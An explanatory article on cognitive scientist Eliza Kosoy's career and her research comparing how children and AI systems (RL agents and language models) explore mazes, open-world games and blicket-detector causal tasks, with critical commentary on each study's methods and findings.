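# Eliza Kosoy: career and research on how children and machines learn

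## Who is Eliza Kosoy, and what has her career been?

Eliza Kosoy is a cognitive scientist who studies how children learn and compares them with artificial intelligence. Her usual method is to put children and computer programs through the same task, or as nearly the same as she can make it, and to look at what each of them tries and where each goes wrong. The comparison is meant to pay off in both directions. Children learn a great deal from little experience, so some of their habits may be worth building into machines. A program, for its part, has to spell out every step, so it can serve as an exact hypothesis about what a child might be doing. Kosoy worked in laboratories at MIT and Harvard, began a doctorate at UC Berkeley in 2018 and later did research at Google and Google DeepMind. (She is a different person from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment.)

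Much of her work concerns two kinds of program. One is the reinforcement learning (RL) agent, which engineers train by rewarding it for the results of its actions. The agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated room, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. This works well when rewards are frequent, but when they are rare the agent may never find one, so it needs another incentive to explore. Exploration means acting to gain information about an environment rather than to collect a known reward. Young children explore a lot without being prompted, so an RL researcher might want to study them.

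A large language model (LLM) is trained on an enormous number of text passages to predict what comes next, and a model that predicts well enough can also answer questions. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Such models get most of their information about the physical world from what people have written or photographed, whereas a four-year-old has spent years dropping things and hiding under blankets.

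### MIT and Harvard

Kosoy studied mathematics in college and then worked for Joshua Tenenbaum, who runs a computational cognitive science laboratory at MIT, according to Robohub's *Introducing Eliza Kosoy; E-liza Dolls* (2021), a short profile on a robotics news site. Neither the profile nor her other public biographies name the college or give the year of her degree. Wonderfest's *Eliza Kosoy*, a 2020 biography from a science-outreach organisation, adds two senior researchers she worked with in the same period: Laura Schulz at MIT, who studies how children explore and explain, and Elizabeth Spelke at Harvard, known for her work on what infants understand about objects before anyone teaches them.

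Exact dates for these posts are missing. Kosoy was at MIT by 2017, the year of her first listed paper, and her time there ended in 2018, when she began her doctorate at Berkeley. She worked at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), an MIT centre that supports collaboration between disciplines on the study of intelligence. CBMM's web page *Eliza Kosoy* lists her as a research assistant, and its page *Joshua Tenenbaum* lists her in the same role among his past advisees. Those advisees also include Kelsey Allen, then a graduate student, who became her co-author at Google DeepMind years later.

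### Learning a letter from one example

Her first paper grew out of a well-known result from Tenenbaum's group. People can often learn a new concept from a single example, while machine-learning programs of the time needed tens or hundreds. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) built a model that narrowed this gap for handwritten characters from the world's alphabets. In their main test, the model gets one image of an unfamiliar character and must pick out another example of it from a set.

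The model treats each character as a small program: a recipe for drawing it, with strokes that follow one another in some order and join in some arrangement. Given an image, it searches for the recipe that best explains what it sees, using Bayes' rule:

P(recipe | image) ∝ P(image | recipe) × P(recipe)

The first term on the right measures how well a recipe reproduces the image, and the second measures how plausible the recipe is before the image is considered, based on characters the model has already learned. Learning some alphabets therefore makes a new one easier, which psychologists call learning to learn. On the one-shot test, the model reached human level and outperformed the deep-learning systems of its day.

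Those humans, however, were adults who had been writing for decades. Learning to learn would presumably happen in small children who are just starting to draw, so Kosoy, Lake and Tenenbaum studied children aged 3 to 5 in *One-shot Learning and Classification in Children* (2017). They reasoned that if recognising a character involves working out how to draw it, children who are better at finding the right movements for drawing or tracing should also be better at classifying new objects and characters. Their preliminary results suggested "at least a weak relationship" between the two abilities, independent of age.

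That is modest support. Ruling out age matters because older children do better at nearly everything, so age alone would produce such a correlation. But attention or patience could still produce it, and the published abstract doesn't give the number of children or the strength of the relationship.

Four years later, at Berkeley, she returned to the problem with a larger group. In *The Omniglot Jr. challenge*, Kosoy, Belyi and colleagues (2021) collected a new set of letters drawn by children aged 3 to 6. The name comes from Omniglot, the collection of characters used for the 2015 model. They trained that model on the children's data and compared it with the children at classifying and drawing. The model classified more accurately, and its letters looked more like an adult's.

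The model is a success as engineering but closer to a failure as an account of children, since a program that draws better than a four-year-old is evidently not doing what the four-year-old does. Kosoy and her co-authors drew much the same lesson and challenged others to build a model that reproduces the distinctive pattern of mistakes children make. Two learners can reach the same score in quite different ways, and their errors often show the difference. The abstract again gives no sample sizes or accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much better the model did than the children.

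### Objects under a cloth

Her other early project is much better documented. In *Draping an Elephant*, Ullman, Kosoy and colleagues (2019) tested whether young children can reason about an object hidden under a cloth. The paper appeared after her move to Berkeley, but Tenenbaum and Spelke are among its authors, and the idea behind it comes from the MIT years. The idea is that people understand physical scenes by running a rough simulation in their heads, much as a video game engine computes how objects will fall or collide. Three of the same researchers had earlier found that a model with a physics and graphics engine was better at predicting how adults match draped objects than neural networks working from image features.

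Cloth is an interesting case for this theory. Game engines usually handle it in a separate module from rigid bodies and fluids, and the mind might do the same. But cloth is a recent invention. Human ancestors had to reason about rocks and water for far longer, so whatever physical understanding evolution supplied may not cover cloth.

In the first experiment, sixteen children with a median age of 3.9 years played a matching game on a tablet in a children's museum. Each child saw an uncovered object, such as a mug, and had to imagine it under a blanket. The child then chose between two draped shapes below it, the same object and a different one, such as a bench. There were six such pairs, so guessing would give an average of 3 correct answers. The children averaged 4.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.54 to 4.68.

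The second experiment reversed the game with another group of about the same size and age. These children saw a draped shape and chose which of two uncovered objects was under the drape. They averaged 4.26 out of 6 (interval 3.66 to 4.74).

The children did clearly better than chance in both directions but were far from perfect. Before the second game, the researchers also showed them printed pictures of draped objects and asked what was under the cloth. Nearly all the answers were wrong. Across twelve objects, the only correct names were two guesses of "chair" for the chair, while guesses for the headphones included "jelly-fish" and "rainbow machine". Ullman and colleagues had not expected correct answers, and many children said "table" because the experimenter had mentioned one. Still, the results are a reminder that choosing between two options is much easier than recognising an object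 outright.

The results for individual pairs are more revealing than the averages. In both experiments, the children could reliably tell a mug from a bench, headphones from a bus, and a laptop from a bowl, but not a mailbox from a train, a piano from an airplane, or a chair from a camera. With sixteen children, a pair passes the statistical test only if at least thirteen choose correctly, so even twelve correct answers would count as a failure. The overall scores confirm, however, that the children found the last three pairs difficult. If each of the first three pairs had at least thirteen correct answers, the last three can have averaged no more than about 60%.

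Ullman and colleagues tested whether the match between the two experiments could be luck by comparing two hypotheses. On the first, children do well on three of the six pairs in each experiment, but the three in one are unrelated to the three in the other. On the second, the same three are easy both times because of something about the objects. The data favoured the second hypothesis by a factor of 21. It is about that size because there are twenty ways to choose three pairs out of six, so a perfect match would come up by luck about one time in twenty.

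A third experiment tested whether the difficulty lasts into adulthood. Of 120 adults recruited online, 109 passed an attention check and did a version of the first task. They were right 98% of the time, typically answering in about a second. They scored 99% on the pairs that children found easy and 96% on the hard ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the adults' near-perfect scores left little room for a difference.

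It is still unclear how the children did it. A draped mailbox and a draped train both look like long boxes, so a child who only compared outlines would confuse them too. The earlier studies with adults rotated the objects, which makes matching outlines much harder, but this one did not. Ullman and colleagues accept that simple feature-matching could explain the children's success. The study therefore shows that children aged 3 or 4 have some competence with cloth, but it doesn't show that they rely on mental simulation.

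### Berkeley, and a doll that teaches coding

Kosoy began her doctorate in 2018 with Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley. By 2020, when Wonderfest described her as a second-year student, she was working with the university's AI research laboratory, BAIR, and studying children's curiosity in environments that engineers had built to test artificial agents. She first used virtual mazes, then puzzles about cause and effect, and from 2023 she also tested language models. *Eliza Kosoy*, an index of computer-science publications, has 19 entries for her between 2017 and 2025, covering about sixteen separate works because some entries are versions of the same paper. The index omits some of her psychology work, including a 2022 article in the journal *Cognition* on how creative search strategies develop, which Gopnik lists in *Empirical Papers* with Kosoy as second author.

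While working on her doctorate, Kosoy founded E-liza Dolls, a company whose product is an 18-inch doll with a small programmable computer inside. The doll is meant to teach coding and some hardware to girls from about age 5. They write a program on a tablet or phone by dragging blocks of code into place, send it to the doll over Bluetooth, and plug in sensors. Projects include a "truth detector" that uses a pulse sensor and a room alarm that uses a distance sensor.

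Kosoy traces the idea to her time at MIT. In TechCrunch's *Meet E-liza Dolls*, she told the reporter Aisha Malik that she was working in a mostly male AI laboratory in 2017 and concluded that if only one group designed the technology, only that group would benefit. She also thought that most coding toys were made with boys in mind, and said that girls "don't have to sacrifice their interests" to play with educational toys. In *E-liza Dolls*, her application to MIT Solve, a programme for social ventures, she cites a survey she ran at children's museums: 95% of boys aged 5 to 12 preferred to code a race car, and 76% of girls preferred to code a doll. The application gives no sample size, and Kosoy was seeking support for her company, so the figures are best read as part of the company's case for its product.

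TechCrunch dates the idea for the company to 2017 and its founding to 2021, while MIT Solve dates the idea to 2018 and the incorporation to 2022. The company won a place to exhibit at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in 2022 and raised $100,000 from the investment firm AIX Ventures.

Getting the doll to market was harder. In February 2021 Robohub announced a Kickstarter campaign for March. By late 2022 the plan was a campaign in early 2023 and a full release that summer. When Kosoy applied to MIT Solve, after the 2022 conference, the doll was still a prototype with no customers, though more than 100 girls had tried it. She wrote that she was struggling to raise money and lacked business experience. The last dated public showing is listed in Maker Faire's *E-liza Dolls (Dolls that teach girls how to code)*, for a fair in the San Francisco Bay Area in October 2023. There is no sign that the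 doll ever went on general sale.

### Google, and her present role

Kosoy's work at Google began with internships. The Org's career profile, *Eliza Kosoy*, gives no dates for them but describes them as research on children's and adults' mental models of AI, meaning their ideas of what it is and how it works. It then lists her as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

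Better evidence for the DeepMind post comes from *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues, March 2025), which tested whether such models grasp simple geometry. The paper lists Kosoy under Google DeepMind, with a Google email address, and only her co-author Annya Dahmani under Berkeley. Kosoy may still have been at the university, since student researchers commonly list the company where they did the work.

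The Org describes her as a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, a student researcher at Google DeepMind and the founder of E-liza Dolls. The profile is undated, so the March 2025 paper is the latest dated evidence of her position, and either source may well be out of date. No dissertation, graduation date or 2026 appointment has been found, so it is unclear whether she has finished the degree or where she works now.

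## How do children and AI agents explore the same virtual world?

When Kosoy arrived at Berkeley, RL researchers had several ways to make an agent explore. The simplest is to have it take a random action now and then. A more elaborate one is intrinsic motivation, which RL researchers borrowed from psychology, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The programmer adds a bonus to the agent's reward for reaching places it has rarely visited, or places where it failed to predict what would happen next. But the programs with the best scores on Atari video games often still relied on random moves and a huge amount of computation.

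Human curiosity inspired many of these methods, but few researchers had compared the resulting agents with people, and fewer still with children. Developmental psychologists often watch a child play freely with a real toy for a few minutes, while RL researchers usually give an agent a goal in a simple two-dimensional game and let it practise for millions of steps. Psychologists knew that preschoolers play longer with a toy when it is unclear how it works, and Liquin and Gopnik found evidence that children may explore more than adults and that this affects what they learn. Researchers had not yet established whether these findings held in the environments where agents learn.

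### Children in a virtual maze

In *Curiouser and Curiouser* (2019), Kosoy, Deepak Pathak and colleagues put children into the agents' environment, using mazes built with DeepMind software. Pathak and another co-author, Pulkit Agrawal, had helped create the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which gives an agent a bonus for surprise. The published abstract covers only pilot data and has no figures. It reports that children explored readily without prompting, and that those who explored better also tended to be better at finding a goal later, even when the first route was blocked.

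A year later, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) described the full method in *Exploring Exploration*. They used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment that runs on the engine of the video game Quake. Children and agents could see the same maze, and the children steered with a custom controller built around an Arduino, a small hobbyist circuit board. The controller offered the same four actions an agent has: move forward, move back, turn left and turn right.

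The children were 4 and 5 years old. Each first explored a maze without being given a goal, for three minutes according to a blog post by Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020). The researchers then placed a "gummy" in the same layout and asked the child to find it. In a third part, they blocked the most direct route, a design taken from the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in the 1940s.

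An algorithm sorted the children into groups that had seen similar amounts of the maze in the first part. The group sizes come from slides that Kosoy and colleagues showed at a 2020 workshop.

| Group | Children | Share of maze seen | Average steps to the gummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 9 | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 10 | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 11 | 71% | 66 |

Children who explored more tended to finish the search in fewer steps, but nearly all the gain was in the top group. Medium explorers saw twice as much of the maze as low explorers but saved only about 5 steps. The results cover thirty of a planned fifty children, and the researchers published no measure of variation within each group. With about ten children per group, a few very slow searches could change an average substantially.

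The researchers took the result to suggest that exploring without a goal helps a child find a goal later. They may well be right, since a child who has already seen a corridor knows where it leads, but they didn't assign some children to explore more than others. A child who was older or better with the controller would probably both cover more ground in three minutes and waste fewer moves afterwards. Giving randomly chosen children more time in the maze, then checking whether they search faster, could separate the effect of exploring from that of age or skill. The blocked maze also gives some reason for caution. In the 2019 abstract, the correlation held when the route was blocked, but in 2020 Kosoy and colleagues found no correlation there and said they would look into it further.

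### How systematic were the children?

The second measure compares the children's choices with depth-first search, a standard algorithm for exploring a maze. The algorithm follows a path to its end, then goes back to the most recent untried branch and follows that. A child's step matches the algorithm if it enters an adjacent new cell or, when there is none, heads back towards the most recent untried branch. The researchers scored only decision points, meaning cells without exactly two neighbours, because a long corridor would produce a run of easy matches.

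Children matched the algorithm 89.61% of the time without a goal and 96.04% of the time with one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0073). The paper suggests that children built a mental map during free exploration and then used it to search efficiently. The blog post offers a simpler interpretation, that a goal makes children more systematic.

The design can't separate these possibilities, because the search always came after free exploration. By then the children had both seen the layout and practised with the controller. The search also ended when they found the gummy, while free exploration left them time to revisit places, which is mostly what the measure counts as a mismatch.

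The high percentages are also hard to interpret. Dead ends count as decision points, and the only move from one is back out, which always matches. The researchers give no figure for a player who moves at random, so it is unclear how far above chance 90% is.

*Exploring Exploration* mostly offers predictions about the agents rather than measurements. Kosoy and colleagues expected that most deep RL agents, which are controlled by neural networks, would not show this orderly search. They argue that a typical agent has to find an interesting area by chance, after which the novelty bonus draws it back until the area stops being interesting. They call such agents retrospective explorers, in contrast to prospective ones that go looking for what they don't know. This is a plausible account of novelty bonuses, but it doesn't cover all of RL. The workshop slides list methods that steer an agent towards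 whatever it is most uncertain about, and label them prospective.

Children and agents also bring different knowledge and skills to the same maze. Children already know what walls and prizes are, and they understand spoken instructions. An agent starts with almost no knowledge and does most of its exploring during training, though it has no trouble using a controller. Kosoy and her coauthors proposed narrowing this gap by first training agents on many generated mazes.

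### Apples on the path

A second experiment concerned whether rewards arrive at many points along the way (dense rewards) or seldom or only at the end (sparse rewards). RL agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, but they then have less incentive to explore, and what they learn may fail when conditions change.

Kosoy and colleagues planned to test this on sixty children aged 4 to 6. In the dense condition, a trail of apples led the child to the goal. In the sparse condition, as described in the appendix, the child explored a maze with no apples and no goal. The main text includes a third condition, with a goal but no trail. All the children then looked for the goal without apples, and then again with the main route blocked. Each child did this in two mazes.

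The researchers predicted that the apples would help at first but hurt later. They expected that a child who had only followed the trail would know one route and be stuck when it closed, and that some RL agents might never find the goal. In the early data, children with apples did explore less, but they did no worse when the route was blocked. This surprised the researchers, who had no explanation for it and gave no figures.

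They described it as a case where agents behave differently from children. That goes further than the evidence, because they report no agent's performance on the task. If the result holds up, one possible explanation is that young children quickly go back to exploring when a plan fails. Another is that the mazes were small enough for a child to find a detour without exploring much beforehand.

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues took the agent comparison somewhat further in a later version presented to the Cognitive Science Society. By then they had tested sixty children aged 4 to 6. They compared the children's moves turn by turn with those of ICM and depth-first search in the same maze, and wrote that they could show where and when the children differed. The abstract doesn't include those details or the size of the differences. In 2022, after a further study on causal learning, *Learning Causal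 Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy and her co-authors still listed as open questions which rewards and environments would make an agent explore as children do.

### An open world with no instructions

Kosoy's next exploration study had full agent results and a much richer virtual world. She worked on it with Aly Lidayan, Yuqing Du and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley's AI laboratory, and with Gopnik and Maria Rufova. Du was first author on the 2023 workshop versions. Lidayan, Du and Kosoy share first authorship of the fuller 2025 paper, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. Kosoy helped design the experiment, collected data from children and adults, and worked on the analysis.

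The game was Crafter, which is similar to Minecraft but simpler and played on a flat grid. The player gathers wood and stone, builds tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights off attackers. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the player must collect enough wood before placing a crafting table. When the character dies, the player starts again in a new world with nothing. The researchers lengthened the daylight and removed five advanced actions so the rest would fit on a game controller.

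Participants watched a short video about the buttons and could then play for up to 20 minutes, without being given a goal or shown a score. The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum but analysed only 26, all at least 8 years old, mainly because the game proved too hard for younger ones. The 24 adults came from the Berkeley campus. Of the children, 77% had played Minecraft before, compared with 54% of the adults.

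The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with thirteen copies of each kind:

- NovelD earns a bonus for crossing from familiar territory into new territory.
- APT earns a bonus for reaching a wide variety of states.
- The third agent, called Reward, earns points for unlocking achievements and staying healthy.

A fourth player pressed buttons at random. At the pace people played, about five steps a second, a million steps is some 55 hours.

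Adults outscored children on four of the five measures of progress, all except breadth, and outscored both curiosity-driven agents on all five. The Reward agent matched adults on the average number of achievements per game, though that is close to what it was trained to maximise. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

This neither supports nor contradicts the idea that children explore more than adults. Far more children than adults quit early, including some who were progressing quickly, so adults may have earned more total achievements partly because they were more patient.

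### What were the players after?

The paper's main question is whether people's exploration fits any of three quantities that researchers have proposed as the aim of curiosity. A "state" here combines what the player is facing, what they are carrying, and any gain in health or supplies.

Entropy measures how varied the player's states are:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. It is zero for a player who never leaves one state and highest for a player who divides the time evenly among many.

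Information gain measures how new the player's experiences are. Trying an action in a given state for the first time adds log 2, or about 0.69, and trying it there for the tenth time adds about 0.10. The researchers average these values over all the player's actions in a game.

Empowerment measures control. For each state it is the largest possible mutual information between the player's action and the state that follows:

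E(s) = max I(action; next state | s)

with the maximum taken over all ways of mixing the available actions. If every button has the same effect, empowerment is zero. If eight buttons reliably do eight different things, it is log 8. The researchers add this up over all states, using only what the player has experienced.

People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can gain plenty of information by pressing useless buttons in every new place. It was also the only measure on which children matched adults, and both groups stayed well above the agents throughout. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment climbed steadily. Lidayan and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later. They did not train such an agent, or any agent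 that pursues empowerment.

I would expect much of this correlation even if no player cared about variety or control.

A state includes what the player is carrying, so making a pickaxe opens up states that a player without one can't reach, which tends to raise entropy. Total empowerment also tends to grow as a player tries more actions in more states. Progress in the game therefore raises both measures, whatever the player's motive. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on how they define a state. APT earned a bonus for variety but had the lowest entropy of the three trained agents, possibly because its bonus used a different, more abstract description of the game.

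Prior knowledge is another difficulty, since people already know that water is for drinking and an agent has to learn this. Lidayan and colleagues reply that knowledge alone is useless to an agent without an objective. That is a fair defence of studying objectives, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap between adults and agents comes from knowledge and how much from objectives.

The findings also changed between versions. *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023) reported in its abstract that entropy, empowerment and information gain were all associated with success in both people and curiosity-driven agents. In another version of the abstract, posted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a Berkeley research centre, all three were associated with success in people, but not consistently in agents. By 2025, information gain was no longer associated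 with success in people. The associations of entropy and empowerment with human success appear in every version, so they are the safer findings. The result for information gain seems to depend on details of the analysis.

The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Children spoke about 16 words a minute and adults about 8. GPT-3.5, a language model, classified which remarks expressed goals ("I need meat!") and which were questions. Goals made up 21% of children's remarks and 10% of adults'. Children who more often voiced goals unlocked more achievements per game, a strong correlation of 0.8, but asking questions was not correlated with achievements.

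However, only ten children talked enough to be included, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Naming a goal may help a child stay focused, as some psychologists have long argued, but learning more about the game, such as that stone makes a better pickaxe, also gives a child more goals to name.

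## How do children and machines work out what causes what?

A player who finds out that stone makes a better pickaxe has learned something about cause and effect, but Crafter is too complex to show how the player learned it. Developmental psychologists have a much simpler tool, the blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. Psychologists call those objects blickets, a made-up word, and the child has to work out which objects they are. Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel described the detector in 2000, and in later experiments children as young as 18 months could draw causal conclusions from it.

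The machine can follow a disjunctive rule, under which one blicket is enough to light it, or a conjunctive rule, under which it takes at least two. A learner may also come to expect one kind of rule rather than another, and this more general belief is called a causal overhypothesis. It narrows the search for causes. For example, someone who wants light in an unfamiliar flat tries the switches because they already believe that switches control lights, even if they don't know which switch controls which light.

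Adults tend to expect disjunctive rules. Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues found in 2014 that preschoolers were more willing than adults to accept a conjunctive rule when the evidence supported one. In that study, the experimenter decided what went on the machine. Kosoy and her co-authors wanted to know whether children could produce the evidence themselves.

### Lighting the machine and learning the rule

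The calculation here is only an illustration of what a good experimenter would do, but it starts from the same possibilities that the researchers gave their computer models in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*.

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C. If the rule is disjunctive, the blickets could be any one of the objects, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible structures. If the rule is conjunctive, there must be at least two blickets, which makes four more. Assume all eleven are equally likely.

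Now put A on the detector alone. It lights up under four of the eleven structures, namely the disjunctive ones in which A is a blicket. If a test lights the detector with probability p, the information it can be expected to yield is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 4/11 this comes to about 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a test with two outcomes. Putting all three objects on the detector lights it whichever structure is true, so p = 1 and the test gives no information. An agent rewarded whenever the light comes on should therefore put everything on the detector every time, and would never find out which objects are blickets.

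If A alone lights the detector, four structures remain, and testing B and then C identifies the right one. If A alone doesn't light it, seven remain, and a good next test is A and B together, which splits them into groups of four and three. This strategy takes three or four tests in total, averaging 3.55 across the eleven structures. No strategy has a lower average, because each test has only two outcomes.

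### What the children did

The researchers tested 85 children aged 4 and 5 at a science museum with a virtual detector. Each child first watched a video of two other detectors, one striped and one with polka dots. For about half the children, the video showed that one was disjunctive and the other conjunctive. The rest saw evidence that fitted many rules.

Each child then got a third detector with three new objects, two of which were blickets, and was told that it could work like either of the first two. In each group, this detector was conjunctive for about half the children and disjunctive for the others, giving a two-by-two design. The children could test the objects as much as they liked before saying which were blickets.

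| Video showed | New detector | Children | Average tests | Different combinations tried | Seconds until first light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | Conjunctive | 22 | 12.7 | 5.4 | 24 |
| Both rules | Disjunctive | 23 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 12 |
| Ambiguous evidence | Conjunctive | 20 | 12.2 | 3.9 | 22 |
| Ambiguous evidence | Disjunctive | 20 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 12 |

On average, the children turned on the light within half a minute but kept playing for about three minutes in all, so they were clearly interested in more than turning it on. The rule made little difference to how long they played or how many tests they ran, even though a disjunctive detector is easier to set off.

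What the children had seen beforehand mattered more. Among those who had seen both rules, 71% generated enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected children who knew the possible rules to explore less, but these children ran more tests and tried more combinations. The low figure for the other group is not very surprising, because they tried fewer than four combinations on average and even a perfect experimenter needs about three and a half.

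The 71% describes the evidence, however, not what the children concluded from it. In every condition, children said "blicket" more often for real blickets than for other objects, but they made many mistakes. Seeing both rules led to clearly better answers only when the new detector was disjunctive. The researchers didn't ask children which rule applied, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer at this age.

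### Wider hypotheses or noise?

The researchers compared the children with two ideal learners. At each step, one chose the test expected to give the most information, while the other minimised the expected total number of tests. These ideal learners needed an average of 3.5 to 4.0 tests to identify the structure, depending on their starting assumptions. Children ran far more tests, but many still didn't collect the evidence they needed.

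Much of the extra testing was repetition. Children often tried a combination again, and about two thirds of them put the same objects on in a different order. Roughly one in six tested the detector with nothing on it. One child seemed to test only the full set of three objects, repeating the test and changing the order. Kosoy and her co-authors think the children were considering possibilities the models left out, such as that order matters or that the machine works only some of the time. Repeating a test is sensible for a learner who takes these possibilities seriously.

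Alternatively, children may have been working on the same problem as the models, but noisily, forgetting what they had tried or pressing buttons for fun. The researchers prefer their own account, but the comparison can't show which is right, because neither ideal learner makes random mistakes. The evidence about order is also weaker than it looks, because a child who puts the same pair on twice without thinking about order will reverse it about half the time. The share of children who varied the order was also almost the same in both groups (67% and 65%), although the researchers thought that the children who had seen both rules could have worked out that order was irrelevant.

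Some individual sequences look deliberate, such as when one child tried single objects and then pairs. A better test would be whether children repeat trials with surprising results more often than trials with expected ones. Children who are checking whether the machine is reliable should do this more than children who are pressing at random.

The researchers leave open how to reward an agent for exploring as children do. They argue that rewarding it for turning on the light won't work, and that rewarding it for naming the blickets would just reproduce the ideal learners. They also considered training agents on a wider range of rules, but it is unclear which rules to include.

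### The 2022 benchmark

Several computer scientists worked with Kosoy and Gopnik on this study and on the benchmark for machines that followed. John Canny and David Chan were at Berkeley, where Canny's laboratory hosts the benchmark's code. Jessica Hamrick, Nan Rosemary Ke and Sandy Huang were at DeepMind, which helped fund the benchmark. All but Ke had already worked on the maze study, and Ke had led earlier research on how well RL systems discover causes. The papers don't list individual roles, though Chan and Kosoy are marked as equal contributors to the benchmark.

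Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, tested several kinds of program with the detector. An agent could run tests within a limit of 25 steps and chose when to start a quiz about the three objects. It gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each mistake. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what was difficult for machines of the time.

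Kosoy and colleagues trained agents with two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and PPO2, for up to 3 million steps. The agents could learn the task when they had seen every possible rule in training, especially if the network had a memory, but they did badly on rules held out of training. They could quickly tell a conjunctive detector from a disjunctive one, but not which objects were the blickets. The researchers concluded that the agents were mostly memorising patterns, though they noted that with so few possible rules there may not have been enough examples to generalise from.

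A third program, a decision transformer, learned by imitating recordings of other players. When the recordings came from a player acting at random, its average reward was only 0.16 out of 3. The random player had a 50% chance of starting the quiz at every step, so many recordings contained hardly any testing. When the researchers made the random player explore for 15 steps before the quiz, the reward rose to 2.37. Recordings from trained A2C and PPO2 agents led to a reward of at most 0.74, so the transformer learned better from random testing than from agents that started the quiz quickly. But forcing the RL agents to explore made them perform worse.

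The task was easier in one respect for the language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, because they didn't have to choose any tests. The researchers described the demonstrations in words and then gave them a full set of results for the new detector. GPT-3 always included the real blickets in its answer but named too many objects, with six or seven wrong ones in three of the four conditions. Some of the wrong objects belonged to the earlier machines. PaLM did better, getting everything right when it had two worked examples that covered both rules, but it struggled when the examples left the rules unclear.

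These comparisons are too limited to support any ranking. The language-model results consist of twelve entries, one for each combination of condition, model and prompt, and slightly different wording might have changed several of them. The RL agents received symbols instead of pictures and could place several objects in a single move, which spared them work that the children had to do. But, as in the mazes, they lacked the children's knowledge of the world. The benchmark paper also describes these tasks as easy for children to master, which overstates the children's performance, since many of the 85 failed to collect enough evidence.

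### Newer language models

Since then, researchers have let language models run their own tests on text versions of the detector. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek models and others with four or eight objects. The models did reasonably well with disjunctive rules but much worse with conjunctive ones, although an ideal learner could solve both. Most still fell short on conjunctive rules when the researchers supplied perfect evidence, so the models' poor choice of tests was only part of the problem. In a separate test with ambiguous evidence, the models, like adults but unlike four-year-olds, leaned towards disjunctive rules even after hints that the detector was conjunctive.

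GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models with the children in Kosoy's study. The models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner when the detector was disjunctive, whereas the children explored both kinds of detector equally. The researchers treat this as another sign of bias in the models, but it may not be, because Kosoy's ideal learners also needed fewer tests for disjunctive detectors. An efficient learner with three objects should therefore stop sooner on these detectors, and on this measure the children departed from the ideal.

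The researchers removed most of the bias without retraining the model. They had it write many possible rules as short programs, discard duplicates, treat the remaining rules as equally likely, and choose tests that would eliminate as many of them as possible. With enough rules on the list, the model did as well on conjunctive detectors as on disjunctive ones.

A year later, the best model no longer needed this help. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues gave adults and six models a detector and four objects, two of them blickets. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" to reduce the influence of earlier studies. A correct answer had to name both the rule and the exact set of objects.

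| Learner | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 was right more often than the adults under both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the top humans on conjunctive rules, but they chose those six people from the participants who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. The top humans searched more efficiently, averaging 8.5 tests for a conjunctive detector, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5 in the trials it solved and 11.2 for all successful adults.

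Adults in the study who only watched another person's tests identified the conjunctive blickets 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who ran the tests themselves. Some of the advantage that earlier studies found for children may therefore have arisen because the adults could only watch. This lends some support to Kosoy's choice to let children run their own tests, although she tested no adults for comparison.

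Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, extended Kosoy's benchmark and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard conjunctive and disjunctive tasks every time, though the prompt had told it that those were the two possible rules. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, then tested rules that the prompt didn't mention. When the right objects lit the detector only 70% of the time, the model succeeded in 77% of trials. When the order of the objects mattered, it was near perfect in one version of the task and succeeded 20% of the time in another.

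Kosoy and her co-authors think the children were testing whether order or chance affected the detector. In the 2022 study, order never mattered and the detector never failed, so nobody can tell from it whether the children's extra tests would have led them to the right answer. It would be interesting to give children detectors that do depend on order or chance.

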